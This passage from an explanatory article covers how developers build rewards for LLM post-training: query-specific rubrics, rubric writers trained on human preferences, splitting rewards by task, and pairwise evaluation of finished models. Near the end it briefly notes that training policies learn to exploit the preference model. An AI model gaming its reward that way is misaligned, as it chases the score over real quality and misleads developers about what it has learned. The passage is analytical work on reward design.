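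The source of the criteria therefore matters as much as the source of ordinary labels. Lv and colleagues distinguish fixed rubrics, which apply to every request, from rubrics tailored to one query. People can write fixed rubrics, but nobody can write a tailored one by hand for every training prompt. A language model can, but *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rubrics written from a prompt alone typically assess surface coherence and clarity. That would bring back the preference for good presentation that correctness labels were meant to remove. The paper proposes having the model research each question first, then turn the facts, constraints and common mistakes it finds into criteria.

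Developers can also train the rubric writer on human preferences. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses one model to write criteria for a prompt and another to compare two answers by them. Both models receive a reward when the comparison matches the recorded human preference. This training signal is the same pairwise label used in RLHF, so a rubric that leads the judge to the preferred answer receives the full reward even if that answer contains an error. However, developers can read the criteria behind a judgment and correct them.

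### How developers divide the reward

Developers commonly divide rewards by task, using correctness checks for mathematics and code, and rubrics or preference models for open-ended requests. Even in mathematics, a pass-or-fail check gives two correct solutions the same reward when one is twice as long or switches language halfway through. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or the length of the reasoning, and cites 2026 technical reports from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi.

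Developers who use different rewards for different tasks still have to decide how much each reward counts within a training run. DeepSeek-R1's developers, for example, used their preference reward model only near the end of training. Other developers may weight the rewards differently, and the right weighting depends on how quickly their policies learn to exploit the preference model.

Developers also still use pairwise judgment to evaluate their models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, compares pairs of answers to rate the model's Chinese writing against that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 527 comparisons of written reports, only 15 ended in a tie. This kind of task has no reference answer to check against, though the results concern finished models rather than training rewards.
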